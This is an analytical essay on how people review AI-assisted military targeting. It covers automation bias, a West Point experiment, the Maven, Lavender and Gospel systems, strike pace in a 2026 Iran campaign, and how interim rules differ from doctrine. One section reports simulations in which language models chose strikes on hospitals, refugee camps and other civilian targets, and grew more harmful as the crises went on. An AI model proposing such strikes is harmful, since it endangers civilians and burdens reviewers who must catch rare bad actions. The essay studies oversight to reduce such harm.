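Human reviewers can err through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject it even when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates algorithm aversion with the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under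 extreme stress.

### An experiment with West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues also report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point decided whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy. They could tell the two apart by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

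They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results below come from the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to prove the AI right or wrong.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
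| Counted as rejecting right AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often wrong advice misled each group, because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right. The last row is a better guide to how well review catches errors because it covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The cadets still did much better than the public on that measure. The ranges of uncertainty are wide, at roughly 4% to 12% for the cadets and 15% to 21% for the public.

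The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to trust. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. More likely, the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer and the cadet kept that answer. Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice may be true, but these counts don't establish it.

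Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public's rates were almost the same in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' response is encouraging for a commander who wants to tell staff how well a tool performed in tests. But the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets trusted it more because of the description alone, and a supplier's exaggerated claims might mislead them too.

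### From the classroom to a headquarters

The experiment can't show that military training caused the difference. People weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the cadets were better at the task from the start, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 the course director invited, and none was a serving targeting officer with a backlog of files and a superior waiting for them.

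The cadets' task was probably also easier because each chose an answer before seeing any advice. A Maven user may see the yellow box and its label first, and so have no earlier judgment to compare them with. No group in the experiment saw the advice first, so the results don't show how much worse people would do in that order.

The cadets also had the evidence in front of them. A reviewer in a headquarters may have a file that contains nothing to contradict the label, as with the river-town workshop before somebody searched the local notices for evening classes. Even an alert, sceptical and well-trained reviewer can approve the wrong target from such a file.

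Finally, the experiment measured only how people responded to wrong advice, not what they overlook when a machine gives no warning, which psychologists call an error of omission. If a tool normally marks civilians in drone video, an analyst may assume that a street with no marks has no civilians on it.

Other research on military users has mostly examined their attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which military participants trusted AI in theory but held cautious views about its proper use and oversight. Those views are reassuring, but people who favour careful oversight can still miss mistakes when they are tired.

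Studies outside the military suggest that a more accurate tool can make its reviewers less careful. According to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The more accurate tool can still be safer overall. If one tool is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, 2% of its outputs are wrong after review. If a better tool is wrong in 1% of cases and its complacent reviewers catch only 30% of the errors, 0.7% are wrong after review. But most of that safety comes from the tool's accuracy, so a commander who relies on the reviewers to catch errors will be disappointed when conditions change and the tool starts to fail.

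### Language models that choose targets

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, examined what reviewers might face if language models proposed military action. In each simulation, one model ran all six fictional countries in a crisis. On each of 14 turns, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the listed actions were strikes on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, split equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

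| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power plants, serve both civilians and armed forces, so attacking one may be lawful. Drinkall found no clear difference between the models on dual-use targets. Only LLaMA and Gemini had a statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes.

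The models also chose more harmful strikes as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use strike a casualty value, averaged from three real attacks in the past ten years, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average value of the models' chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The values are rough, but the rise suggests that testers who stop after a few exchanges could miss a model's worst proposals.

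Civilian strikes were still a small share of the models' actions. Six countries taking up to three actions in each of 14 turns can take 252 in total, so even LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes would be about 1.4% if the countries used every action. A staff officer reviewing them would have to find three or four bad actions among about 250.

Here the officer could easily catch the error because the hospital was labeled as a hospital on the list. In a real headquarters, a dangerous proposal is more likely to have it mislabeled as a command post. Drinkall's simulations had no human reviewer, so they provide no evidence on whether people would catch either kind of error. They also can't predict how current military systems behave, because they used general commercial models that have since been superseded, and those models played rival governments choosing from a menu that included refugee camps as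 targets. Drinkall presents the work as a proof of concept. Its most useful result for a headquarters is that models given the same instructions behaved very differently, which supports testing again whenever a supplier replaces the model.

### Maven's early accuracy

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from early tests and developers have had years to improve the system since. In those tests, according to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. The public accounts of the 2026 campaign against Iran give numbers of targets and hours saved, but no newer error rate.

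The old figures still illustrate a limit of human review. Suppose an image contains 100 tanks and the software marks 60 of them. An analyst who checks only the marks misses the other 40, whereas an analyst who searched the whole image unaided would find about 84. A missed tank means the force loses a target, but when the software is used to find civilians near a target, the people it misses can be killed, and checking the marks does nothing to prevent that.

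### Lavender and Gospel

The most-cited example of hasty review is Israel's reported use of Lavender, a system that scores people in Gaza as suspected fighters. Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to these sources, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

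An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can approve 180 names an hour, and at a 10 percent error rate about 18 of them would be wrong. Checking for a man's voice would catch the mistake if a fighter's phone now belonged to his sister, but not if it belonged to his brother.

Gospel, which nominates buildings, raises the same concern because of the number of targets. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that its AI-supported targeting unit had produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, up from about 50 a year. Kochavi meant this as praise, and his figures do not cover how long anyone spent checking each building.

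The Israeli military denied Abraham's account of Lavender. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition.

Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions, but Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. They attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept, citing a 2024 Washington Post article.

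In its denial, the military described the independent verification that analysts must do, while the officers described in interviews what they actually did, so both accounts could be true. But six anonymous sources can't establish how common the 20-second reviews were, or whether someone else examined the file before or after them. The military could settle much of this by releasing logs of the time spent on each name and the share of names rejected.

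Under the explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer, commanders accepted a low score to get more targets, and so sent their reviewers a list with more innocent people on it. An officer who faithfully followed that policy would not be showing automation bias, because the mistake was in the policy.

### Minutes per target in Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In a June court filing in a lawsuit against the AI company xAI, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer stated under oath that the company's Grok model had contributed to work in Maven that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". As Just Security describes it, the statement establishes the pace and Grok's involvement, but not what Grok did for any particular target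 or who checked the result.

A simple formula turns such figures into time for review:

minutes per target = reviewers × hours each works × 60 ÷ targets

The numbers of staff in this table are assumptions, because the number of people who reviewed the targets is not public.

| Reviewers | Hours each works | Targets | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 12 | 1,000 | 14.4 minutes |
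| 1 | 96 | 2,000 | 2.9 minutes |
| 20 | 48 | 2,000 | 28.8 minutes |

The single reviewer represents a post that several officers fill in shifts, since one person can't work for 96 hours. That post could be the bottleneck, because a headquarters can add analysts more easily than it can add officers with authority to approve strikes.

The 14.4 minutes per target includes every reviewer's work. If the 20 reviewers are five intelligence analysts, five lawyers, five specialists in civilian harm and five approving officers, each group has 3.6 minutes per target. That is enough time to read a summary, but hardly enough to open the sources behind it.

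These calculations assume that all the work was done on the day of the strikes, which is almost certainly false. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing The Washington Post, reports that officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the attack. If 20 reviewers worked 12 hours a day for the three weeks before the war, each of 1,000 targets could have received about five hours of review. The commander could then properly spend 86 seconds per target confirming that nothing had changed.

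The word "target" adds to the uncertainty, because a reviewer can examine ten hangars at one airfield together, while a force may count them as ten targets. Sources also count different things. O'Connor's figure is for targets struck, while The Decoder reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If both are right, it matters a great deal whether the targets struck were the same as those suggested. A force that strikes all of 1,000 suggested targets has probably not reviewed them very hard, while one that strikes 1,000 out of 3,000 may have.

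Earlier preparation makes it more likely that someone examined the targets, but it doesn't show that anyone did so recently. A target file that took five hours to build in 2015 can be badly wrong in 2026 if nobody has checked it against a current image.

### Whether AI leaves more time for judgment

Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks review at this pace cannot be adequate. He told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to check that intelligence points to a legitimate target, and that mistakes will follow. He thinks armed forces use these systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible.

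The opposing argument is that AI does the slow work of searching and sorting, which leaves people more time to think. US Central Command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise" and make better decisions faster than the enemy can react. AI does save labor. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had needed more than 2,000 people.

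Whether faster software leaves more time for judgment depends on how a commander uses the time saved. If 20 reviewers each work 12 hours on 100 targets, each target gets 144 minutes of review. If software lets the force find 1,000 targets and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets 14.4 minutes, however quickly the software prepares the files. Just Security reports a tenfold increase in targets since Maven's introduction, which fits this pattern.

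A fast start can be justified because striking air defences and missile launchers together in the first hours protects aircrews and denies the enemy time to move. But a commander could delay the strike on a fixed building and have the target checked again while the first wave goes ahead.

The pace of strikes in Iran therefore doesn't prove by itself that human review was nominal. But the claim that AI gave reviewers more time also needs evidence, and the public record suggests that commanders used at least some of the saved time to attack more targets.

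### The strike on the Minab school

The best-documented failure of the campaign's first day is the strike on the girls' elementary school in Minab, which by O'Connor's count killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A US official said the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site, according to an Associated Press reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would hold back its findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the findings were still unreleased.

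O'Connor notes that media reports citing US officials have listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. Over-reliance differs from AI error, which nobody had publicly established by July. A vision model that labelled a playground as a barracks would have made an error. If officers accepted a label that people had entered years earlier because the platform displaying it seemed authoritative, the software may have worked as intended. The reports better support the second explanation, since the error was already in the Defense Intelligence Agency's data.

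Reports that a chatbot chose the school have even less support. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* describes an analysis according to which a chatbot such as Claude played no decisive part in selecting the target. The Asser Institute, citing The New York Times, notes that the strike did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that Claude powered. Maven contains several kinds of model, so knowing that Maven was used is not enough to determine which of them affected the decision.

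A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) says the mission concluded that US forces had deliberately aimed at the school building, and rejected the possibility that a weapon meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray. *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ynetnews, adds that the investigators considered US forces reckless. These findings come from an inquiry rather than a court. If the mission is right that US forces aimed at the building, the mistake happened while people still had a chance to review the target.

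More review time on the first day might not have saved the school, because a reviewer could have spent an extra hour rereading the same outdated file instead of looking at a new image.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Vincennes crew doubted a system that was right. The officers responsible for Minab, however, apparently trusted incorrect data. Telling reviewers to trust machines less would not prevent both kinds of mistake, so reviewers need a way to find out which source is right.

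### Which remedies anyone has tested

Governments have promised remedies for automation bias faster than researchers have tested them. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce this bias, but Kahn and colleagues write that states are still working out which methods are most effective.

| Remedy | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
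| Training | The cadets did better than the public, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of training |
| Screens that prompt users to verify outputs | Experiments in other fields support it |
| Seeded errors | Airports use a version of it; for target review it is a proposal |
| Independent second review | Long-standing practice, but there appears to be no public experiment with AI target nominations |
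| Limits on pace | Proposed only |

To test training, a force could randomly assign half of its new analysts to a course on a tool's typical mistakes, then give all of them the same files. On screen design, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by G. Romeo and D. Conti, which found that the best designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A paragraph on why the software selected a building may therefore help less than a button that opens last week's image beside the old one.

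Seeded errors are false nominations that supervisors plant in the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security does the same with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Seeded errors keep reviewers alert when real errors are rare, and they let supervisors estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 seeded errors, their catch rate is about 80%. If they also rejected 40 real nominations that were wrong, there were probably about 50 wrong nominations in total, and they approved about 10 of them.

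That estimate will be too optimistic if supervisors plant obvious mistakes, such as a hospital labelled as a hospital, because reviewers will catch more of them than they would real errors. Twenty files is also a small sample, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, and the number of real errors left could be as low as 4 or nearly 30. The force must also remove every planted file before the list reaches anyone who can order an attack, so it would be safest to start in exercises.

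The headquarters could easily test independent second review with the same files by showing the first reviewer's decision to one group of second reviewers and not to another. If the group that saw the decision caught far fewer errors, the headquarters would know that its second signature was adding little.

Several Senate bills would require similar tests. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that AI systems used in applying force make no more errors than trained human operators. Early Maven would not have met that standard for identifying tanks. Senator Schiff's bill calls for testing with a realistic civilian presence and for assessments of how people and machines work together. A bill from Senators Kelly and Tom Cotton would require the Pentagon to study whether people who use AI keep their skills. Just Security points out that none of the proposals describes what effective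 training against automation bias should contain.

Lewis adds that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. He also thinks checking results afterwards matters more than deciding whether a person or a machine should make the choice. If a force never studies the effects of its strikes, it can't tell whether its reviewers are catching errors.

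A limit on pace would be the most burdensome remedy because it means attacking fewer targets in a day, and commanders will want to know how many errors it would prevent. An exercise could measure this by having staff review the same 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong, at different speeds. If they caught 60 of the errors at three minutes per file and 85 at fifteen, the faster pace would leave 40 wrong targets on the list instead of 15, and the commander would have to decide whether finishing sooner was worth 25 more wrong targets.

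## How a minimum framework differs from a full revision of doctrine

A commander can, within a week, order an independent second review of every AI-nominated target or a daily limit on the nominations staff handle. Writing the same rules into doctrine usually takes most of a year, but the rules then reach every headquarters and military school instead of a single headquarters.

A minimum framework is the smallest set of legal and command rules that should be in place before an AI-assisted output informs a decision. Doctrine is broader and describes how a force conducts operations and what each part of a staff does. A headquarters that confuses the two may wait years for a manual it does not need, or write a one-page order for a problem that only new posts and training can solve.

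### Orders, directives and doctrine

Military rules come in several forms, and the form determines who has to obey them and who can set them aside.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Who can depart from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that agree to it | Those states and their forces | Nobody in the chain of command |
| Statute | A legislature | That country's government and forces | Only someone the statute authorises |
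| Departmental directive | The defence minister or a deputy | The department's personnel | An official with the power to grant waivers |
| Orders, including rules of engagement | A commander or higher authority | Everyone under that authority | The issuer or a superior |
| Standing operating procedure | A unit or headquarters | Its own staff, if the commander orders them to follow it | The commander |
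| Doctrine | A joint staff, a service or an alliance | Forces in general, as guidance | A commander with good reason |

A lower instrument can be stricter than a higher one but not looser. If a directive requires legal review of a tool, a brigade's procedure can add a local test but can't waive the review.

Doctrine applies more widely than any other military instrument but binds individual officers the least. NATO's official definition describes it as "authoritative" but adds that it "requires judgement in application". In older US joint publications, commanders were instructed to follow the doctrine except in exceptional circumstances. More recent ones describe their contents as "official advice" and make the commander's judgment "paramount in all situations". An officer who disobeys a lawful order may face a court martial, while one who departs from doctrine usually has to explain why.

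Suppose a rule requires an analyst from outside the targeting team to check each nominated building against a second kind of source. The rule would bind more firmly in a division's order than in a joint publication, but the order would cover only that division, and the next commander could cancel it.

Some matters are too general for an order. Vestner cites a description of doctrine as "institutionalized beliefs about what works in war", and argues that a force should decide in its doctrine whether it regards AI as a technical tool or as something closer to an agent. A division commander could put an answer in an order, but that answer would mean little if the neighbouring division took the opposite view.

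### How the United States revises joint doctrine

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) sets a nominal 300 days for revising a joint publication. A writing team has 90 days to produce a draft. The armed services, the combatant commands and other members of the doctrine community then have 120 days to comment on it and settle their disagreements. The remaining time, about 90 days, is for agreeing the scope at the start and preparing the final text at the end. Legal review and signature come afterwards. The length of the process gives many people a chance to catch a bad idea. For example, a service can object that a passage may violate the law of war, although its objection counts as critical only if a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank signs a memo.

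Smaller changes can follow faster routes. A limited update, such as a new appendix, nominally takes 100 days. An urgent change is meant for dangers to personnel, limitations that harm operations, or sudden shifts in priorities. A dangerous fault in a widely used AI tool could plausibly qualify. Officials have seven working days to decide whether a request qualifies and normally allow 14 days for drafting. Comments take three working days, and a meeting follows within ten more working days. Together, these steps take about six weeks before approval.

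The Joint Staff can also publish a joint doctrine note, which fills a gap temporarily and is "neither authoritative nor approved doctrine". A note normally takes 100 days. But its sponsor usually has to brief the proposal at a planning conference that meets about twice a year, so a badly timed proposal could wait six months first and take nearly as long as a full revision. Officials check each year whether the note is still valid, and can then move its contents into a joint publication or rescind it.

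The 300 days begin only after the Joint Staff schedules a revision, and the wait before that can be much longer. The Pentagon reportedly approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026, more than seven years after the 2018 joint edition. Forces adopted AI in the meantime. Just Security, citing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the US military has used Maven in targeting since at least 2019, when it helped in the operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* more broadly criticizes the "slow and incomplete application of lessons" from recent wars to American training and doctrine.

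### The minimum framework

The table below combines the requirements from law, testing, command and review. The times are rough estimates for a headquarters that already has lawyers, analysts and test results.

| Element | Instrument | Who can issue it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review of the tool for its intended task | Directive, then a written approval | The ministry and its reviewers | Weeks to months |
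| Notice before a supplier or ally changes the model | Contract or agreement between countries | Procurement officials or governments | Weeks to months |
| Permitted tasks, excluded tasks and tested conditions | Order | The commander | Days |
| Who may approve an attack, and within what limits | Rules of engagement and delegations | The commander who holds that authority | Hours to days |
| Training and a local test for users | Order | The commander | Days to order and run |
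| A reviewer for each kind of output, with the sources they must see and the time they get | Standing operating procedure | The headquarters | Days |
| An independent check of every target nomination | Order | The commander | A day to order, longer to staff |
| A recorded doubt blocks the target until a named person resolves it | Order and a software setting | The commander and the system's administrator | Days |
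| Power to suspend the tool, and a manual fallback | Order | The commander | Hours |
| A record of outputs, changes and reasons | Standing operating procedure and software | The headquarters | Days |
| An expiry date and events that trigger a review | The order that authorises the tool | Whoever signs it | At once |

A local commander can carry out most of these rules, but not the first two, and good local procedures can't make up for their absence. If a tool needs a legal review and hasn't had one, or if the supplier can replace the model without telling anyone, the commander should keep its outputs out of decisions until someone higher up has solved the problem.

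Issuing a rule is also much quicker than carrying it out. A commander can order an independent check of 100 nominations a day in one sentence. If each check takes 30 minutes, the order creates 50 hours of work a day, more than six analysts can do in eight-hour shifts. A commander with only two spare analysts has to find more or limit nominations to about 32 a day.

A full revision of doctrine would cover some of the same subjects, but it differs from the framework in almost every other way.

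| | Minimum framework | Full revision of doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep unchecked outputs out of decisions | Describe how the whole force should work with AI |
| Scope | Named tools and tasks in one command | Roles, terms and methods across the services |
| Legal force | Mostly binding orders | Authoritative guidance that leaves room for judgment |
| Speed | Hours to weeks, apart from reviews and contracts | Nominally 300 days, plus scheduling and approval |
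| Testing | This tool, under local conditions | Methods that have worked in operations and exercises |
| Expiry | A fixed date or number of outputs | None until someone revises or cancels it |

The difference in testing is a reason not to rush the manual. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joint doctrine should reflect existing capabilities, best practices and validated lessons. Researchers have hardly tested how well people catch errors in AI target nominations, so a manual written now would have to recommend some methods with little evidence that they work. It could describe emerging practices in a "futures" chapter, which the 2025 rules allow, and leave the binding rules to orders for now.

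Doctrine has an advantage over an order because it shapes what people learn before they arrive at a headquarters. Every task on the American list of approved joint tasks cites a joint publication as its main source, and commands use that list for training, exercises and readiness reports. If checking an AI nomination becomes part of such a task, units practise it before a war, whereas new officers may not learn about a check that exists only in a division's order until they are on duty.

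### When interim rules are enough

Whether a force needs new doctrine depends on how far the AI changes the work. If it does an existing task inside existing roles, interim rules may suffice. Doctrine, training and organisation have to change if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

- Does the tool change who nominates targets or proposes plans?
- Does it change the order of the steps?
- Does it change how many staff do the work?
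- Does it change who has authority to decide?

In a team of ten analysts who each read 40 reports a day, an AI tool might draft the evening intelligence summary that one analyst used to write. The same analyst now corrects and signs the draft. The answer to every question is no, so a procedure can cover the new risks, for example by requiring links to the original reports and a search for omissions.

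Suppose the headquarters then decides that the tool lets it manage with four analysts. Each analyst now has 100 of the 400 reports. At six minutes a report, reading them would take ten hours a day instead of four, so the analysts will probably start relying on the summaries. The software hasn't changed, but nobody reads enough of the reports to notice what a summary leaves out, so the answer to the third question becomes yes. The force has to decide how many analysts a headquarters needs and what they are for, which is a matter for doctrine and staffing.

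Vestner expects systems limited to observation to need few doctrinal changes and systems with more "active" tasks to need more, but he also thinks that tools which consolidate, prioritise and frame data will probably require revised doctrine on how forces use information. A summary tool does all three. His concern is reasonable for a tool that every headquarters uses to decide what its commander sees. For one tool in one intelligence section, where analysts still read the reports, new doctrine would add little to a good procedure.

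Bryan Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that planners used to have software propose a kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, but now ask it to decide what to attack, choose the means and then build the kill chains. Such a system might produce a whole strike plan to stop an armoured column, with 60 targets and an aircraft, a weapon and a time for each.

No analyst nominated the targets, so the answer to the first question is yes. The system also chose the weapons before the validation board reviewed the targets, which reverses the usual order. If the board removes six of the 60 targets, the software may rebuild the plan and add six replacements that the board has never seen. About 20 people using Maven have already matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000. With so few people needed, a brigade could produce a plan that once came from a corps, and the brigade's commander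 might expect to approve it.

A standing operating procedure could send the six replacements back to the board, but it could not create new posts, rewrite staff college courses or decide which level of command should approve a plan of this size. Until the force has reorganised around the system, the sensible rule is therefore to let it do less. A commander could let it compare weapons for targets that the board has already validated, which is an existing task, but forbid it to choose the targets.

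The four questions can miss a change in volume. If a detector raises nominations from 30 a day to 300, and the same people review them in the same order with the same authority, all four answers are technically no. But each nomination gets a tenth of the time, a bigger change than adding or removing a few posts. The third question would be better if it covered staff per nomination instead of staff alone.

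### Two early American attempts

The Pentagon tried interim rules soon after chatbots became popular. In August 2023 it set up Task Force Lima, a temporary group, to study generative AI, and the group first produced guidance for the whole department. DefenseScoop's *New interim DOD guidance ‘delves into the risks’ of generative AI* reported the main points of the text, which was for internal use only. Under the guidance, department components should document and manage risks instead of banning the tools. Users must not enter classified or controlled information into public chatbots. They are accountable for decisions they make with AI's help and should check its outputs. The guidance also encouraged them to label documents written with it.

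Of those points, only the restriction on data and the principle of accountability were firm. The rest were recommendations. A spokesperson confirmed that the guidance did not override existing legal, cybersecurity or operational policy, and the services could adopt stricter rules. This approach made the guidance easy to issue quickly, but it also meant that an officer could rely on an unchecked summary without clearly breaking any new rule.

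The Marine Corps issued its own four-page instruction on 4 December 2024. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Distrust and verify’*, it discouraged commands from banning generative AI but made them responsible for tracking their tools, identifying the developers and users, and applying recognised risk assessment methods. It also directed commands to form specialist task forces to work out which tools suited which jobs. The instruction included the line "System users should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use."

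A service-wide instruction to verify AI outputs is sensible but hard to follow, because it can't define verification for every task. A Marine with a one-page AI summary of 40 reports might open two of them or read all 40, and either might count as verification. A unit's procedure can set the standard for a particular task, for example by requiring the analyst to trace every claim about a possible target to the original report.

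Both texts said more detail would follow. The Pentagon closed Task Force Lima in December 2024 and created an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, whose name suggests a shift in emphasis toward speed. Since then, the White House and the Marine Corps have pushed for wider access to AI tools. It is unclear whether later rules have formally replaced either text. An expiry date on each would have forced someone to renew it, replace it or announce that it had lapsed, and a Marine who found the old instruction today would know whether it still applied.

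### Australia's policy and five unit procedures

Australia's March 2026 policy on military AI binds the department, but it doesn't specify what a commander should do with a particular recommendation. An article in The Cove names two doctrine publications as the natural places for that guidance, one on targeting and one on the law of armed conflict. Doctrine writers are still at work, and neither publication yet covers a commander who has seconds to decide on an ally's AI recommendation. The article therefore proposes five procedures that units could try before their next exercise.

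The first is the spoken routine between operator and commander. The second is the flag for recently updated models, which would also cover training data of unknown origin and outputs from a partner.

The third rule requires a second authority to approve strikes above a harm threshold. A unit would set the second officer's rank and the longest delay the check may cause, and it could also apply the rule to every recommendation from a partner's system. The article doesn't specify what happens if the second officer hasn't answered when the time runs out. The unit should state in writing that no answer counts as a refusal, because otherwise the check provides no protection when that officer is busy.

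The fourth is a script of questions for the legal officer. Does the unit's own evidence, without the AI, show that the target is lawful? Is the attack still proportionate given the current estimate of civilian harm? Where did the data come from, and which flags apply? Do Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, regardless of the standard the partner built into the tool? The last question is what the legal officer would ask if given ten more seconds.

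These are good questions, and asking the first would catch many of the failures in earlier cases. But the legal officer in the article's scenario had thirty seconds, which leaves six for each question. Staff would have to answer most of them before the recommendation arrived, for example by recording which independent evidence supports each target on the list. The last question is probably the most useful in those thirty seconds, because it prompts a lawyer to voice a private doubt.

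The fifth procedure is the after-action record of each AI-derived strike. Higher headquarters would pass the lessons from these records to the people who write doctrine, who could then see, for example, that three brigades tried the legal script and only one found it workable at night. Without this procedure, the other four would stay local habits.

The Cove also recommends courses for new officers and staff college students. It quotes an officer who thinks the doctrine cycle is slower than the enemy's and the training cycle is even slower. A procedure can start next week, but the captains who will use it in three years are taking their courses now.

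### The House provisions on doctrine and policy

The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the version that went to the full House on 15 June, appears to call for both kinds of instrument. Section 1089 calls for doctrine, and section 1524 calls for updating policy, including Directive 3000.09, to cover decision support. It is unconfirmed whether either section survived in the December text, and the exact duties under section 1089 would depend on its final wording.

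A revised directive could require every command to keep records of AI target nominations, and an official who ignored it would be breaking a departmental rule. Without doctrine, however, officers might have duties they have not been taught to perform. Doctrine could explain where the nominations enter the targeting cycle and who should examine them, but if Congress asked only for doctrine, commanders could set that guidance aside when they were busy.

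Neither the framework nor the revised doctrine would arrive quickly. The House would give the Pentagon a year after enactment to update its policy, and a new or revised joint publication nominally takes 300 days to reach approval, so the two could appear at about the same time. The Pentagon can issue directives faster when a president insists, and in June Trump gave Hegseth 90 days. But it took more than a decade to reissue Directive 3000.09. Until both documents exist, the rules have to be in orders and procedures.

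### The case for acting first

The simplest argument for a minimum framework is that officers already use the tools. Everyone who uses Maven follows some kind of rule, even if it's only a habit picked up from the previous shift. The law also already applies, so an officer who must take feasible precautions now can't wait 300 days to learn what they are.

Interim rules can also provide the evidence that doctrine lacks. If ten headquarters require independent checks and record the results, the people who revise the manual can compare error rates instead of opinions. Short rules with an end date are also easier to relax, which partly answers Bill Bender's worry about loosening controls as tools improve. If a tool improves, a limit of 12 nominations an hour that lapses in 60 days will hold it back for much less time than the same limit in a manual that may last seven years.

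A force can instead refuse to use AI for targeting until it has proper doctrine, and Human Rights Watch wants governments to suspend such use altogether. Waiting is the better choice for a system that builds whole strike plans, because interim rules cannot supply the staff and training it needs. Waiting is much less attractive for a detector that marks vehicles for an analyst to confirm, since analysts working without it may also miss civilians. The minimum framework doesn't require anyone to use a tool before full doctrine exists, and a commander who cannot meet its terms may not use one.

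### Objections, and how far expiry dates answer them

Critics of stopgaps worry that temporary rules become permanent because nobody has time to replace them. The early American guidance gives this worry some support, because it promised more detail and its status today is unclear. An expiry date makes it easier to notice when a rule has been neglected. If an order authorising a detector ends after 60 days, staff must stop using the detector or request a renewal, and someone above the unit that wants it should decide. The request should include the number of nominations staff rejected, the results of any tests with planted errors and every reported incident.

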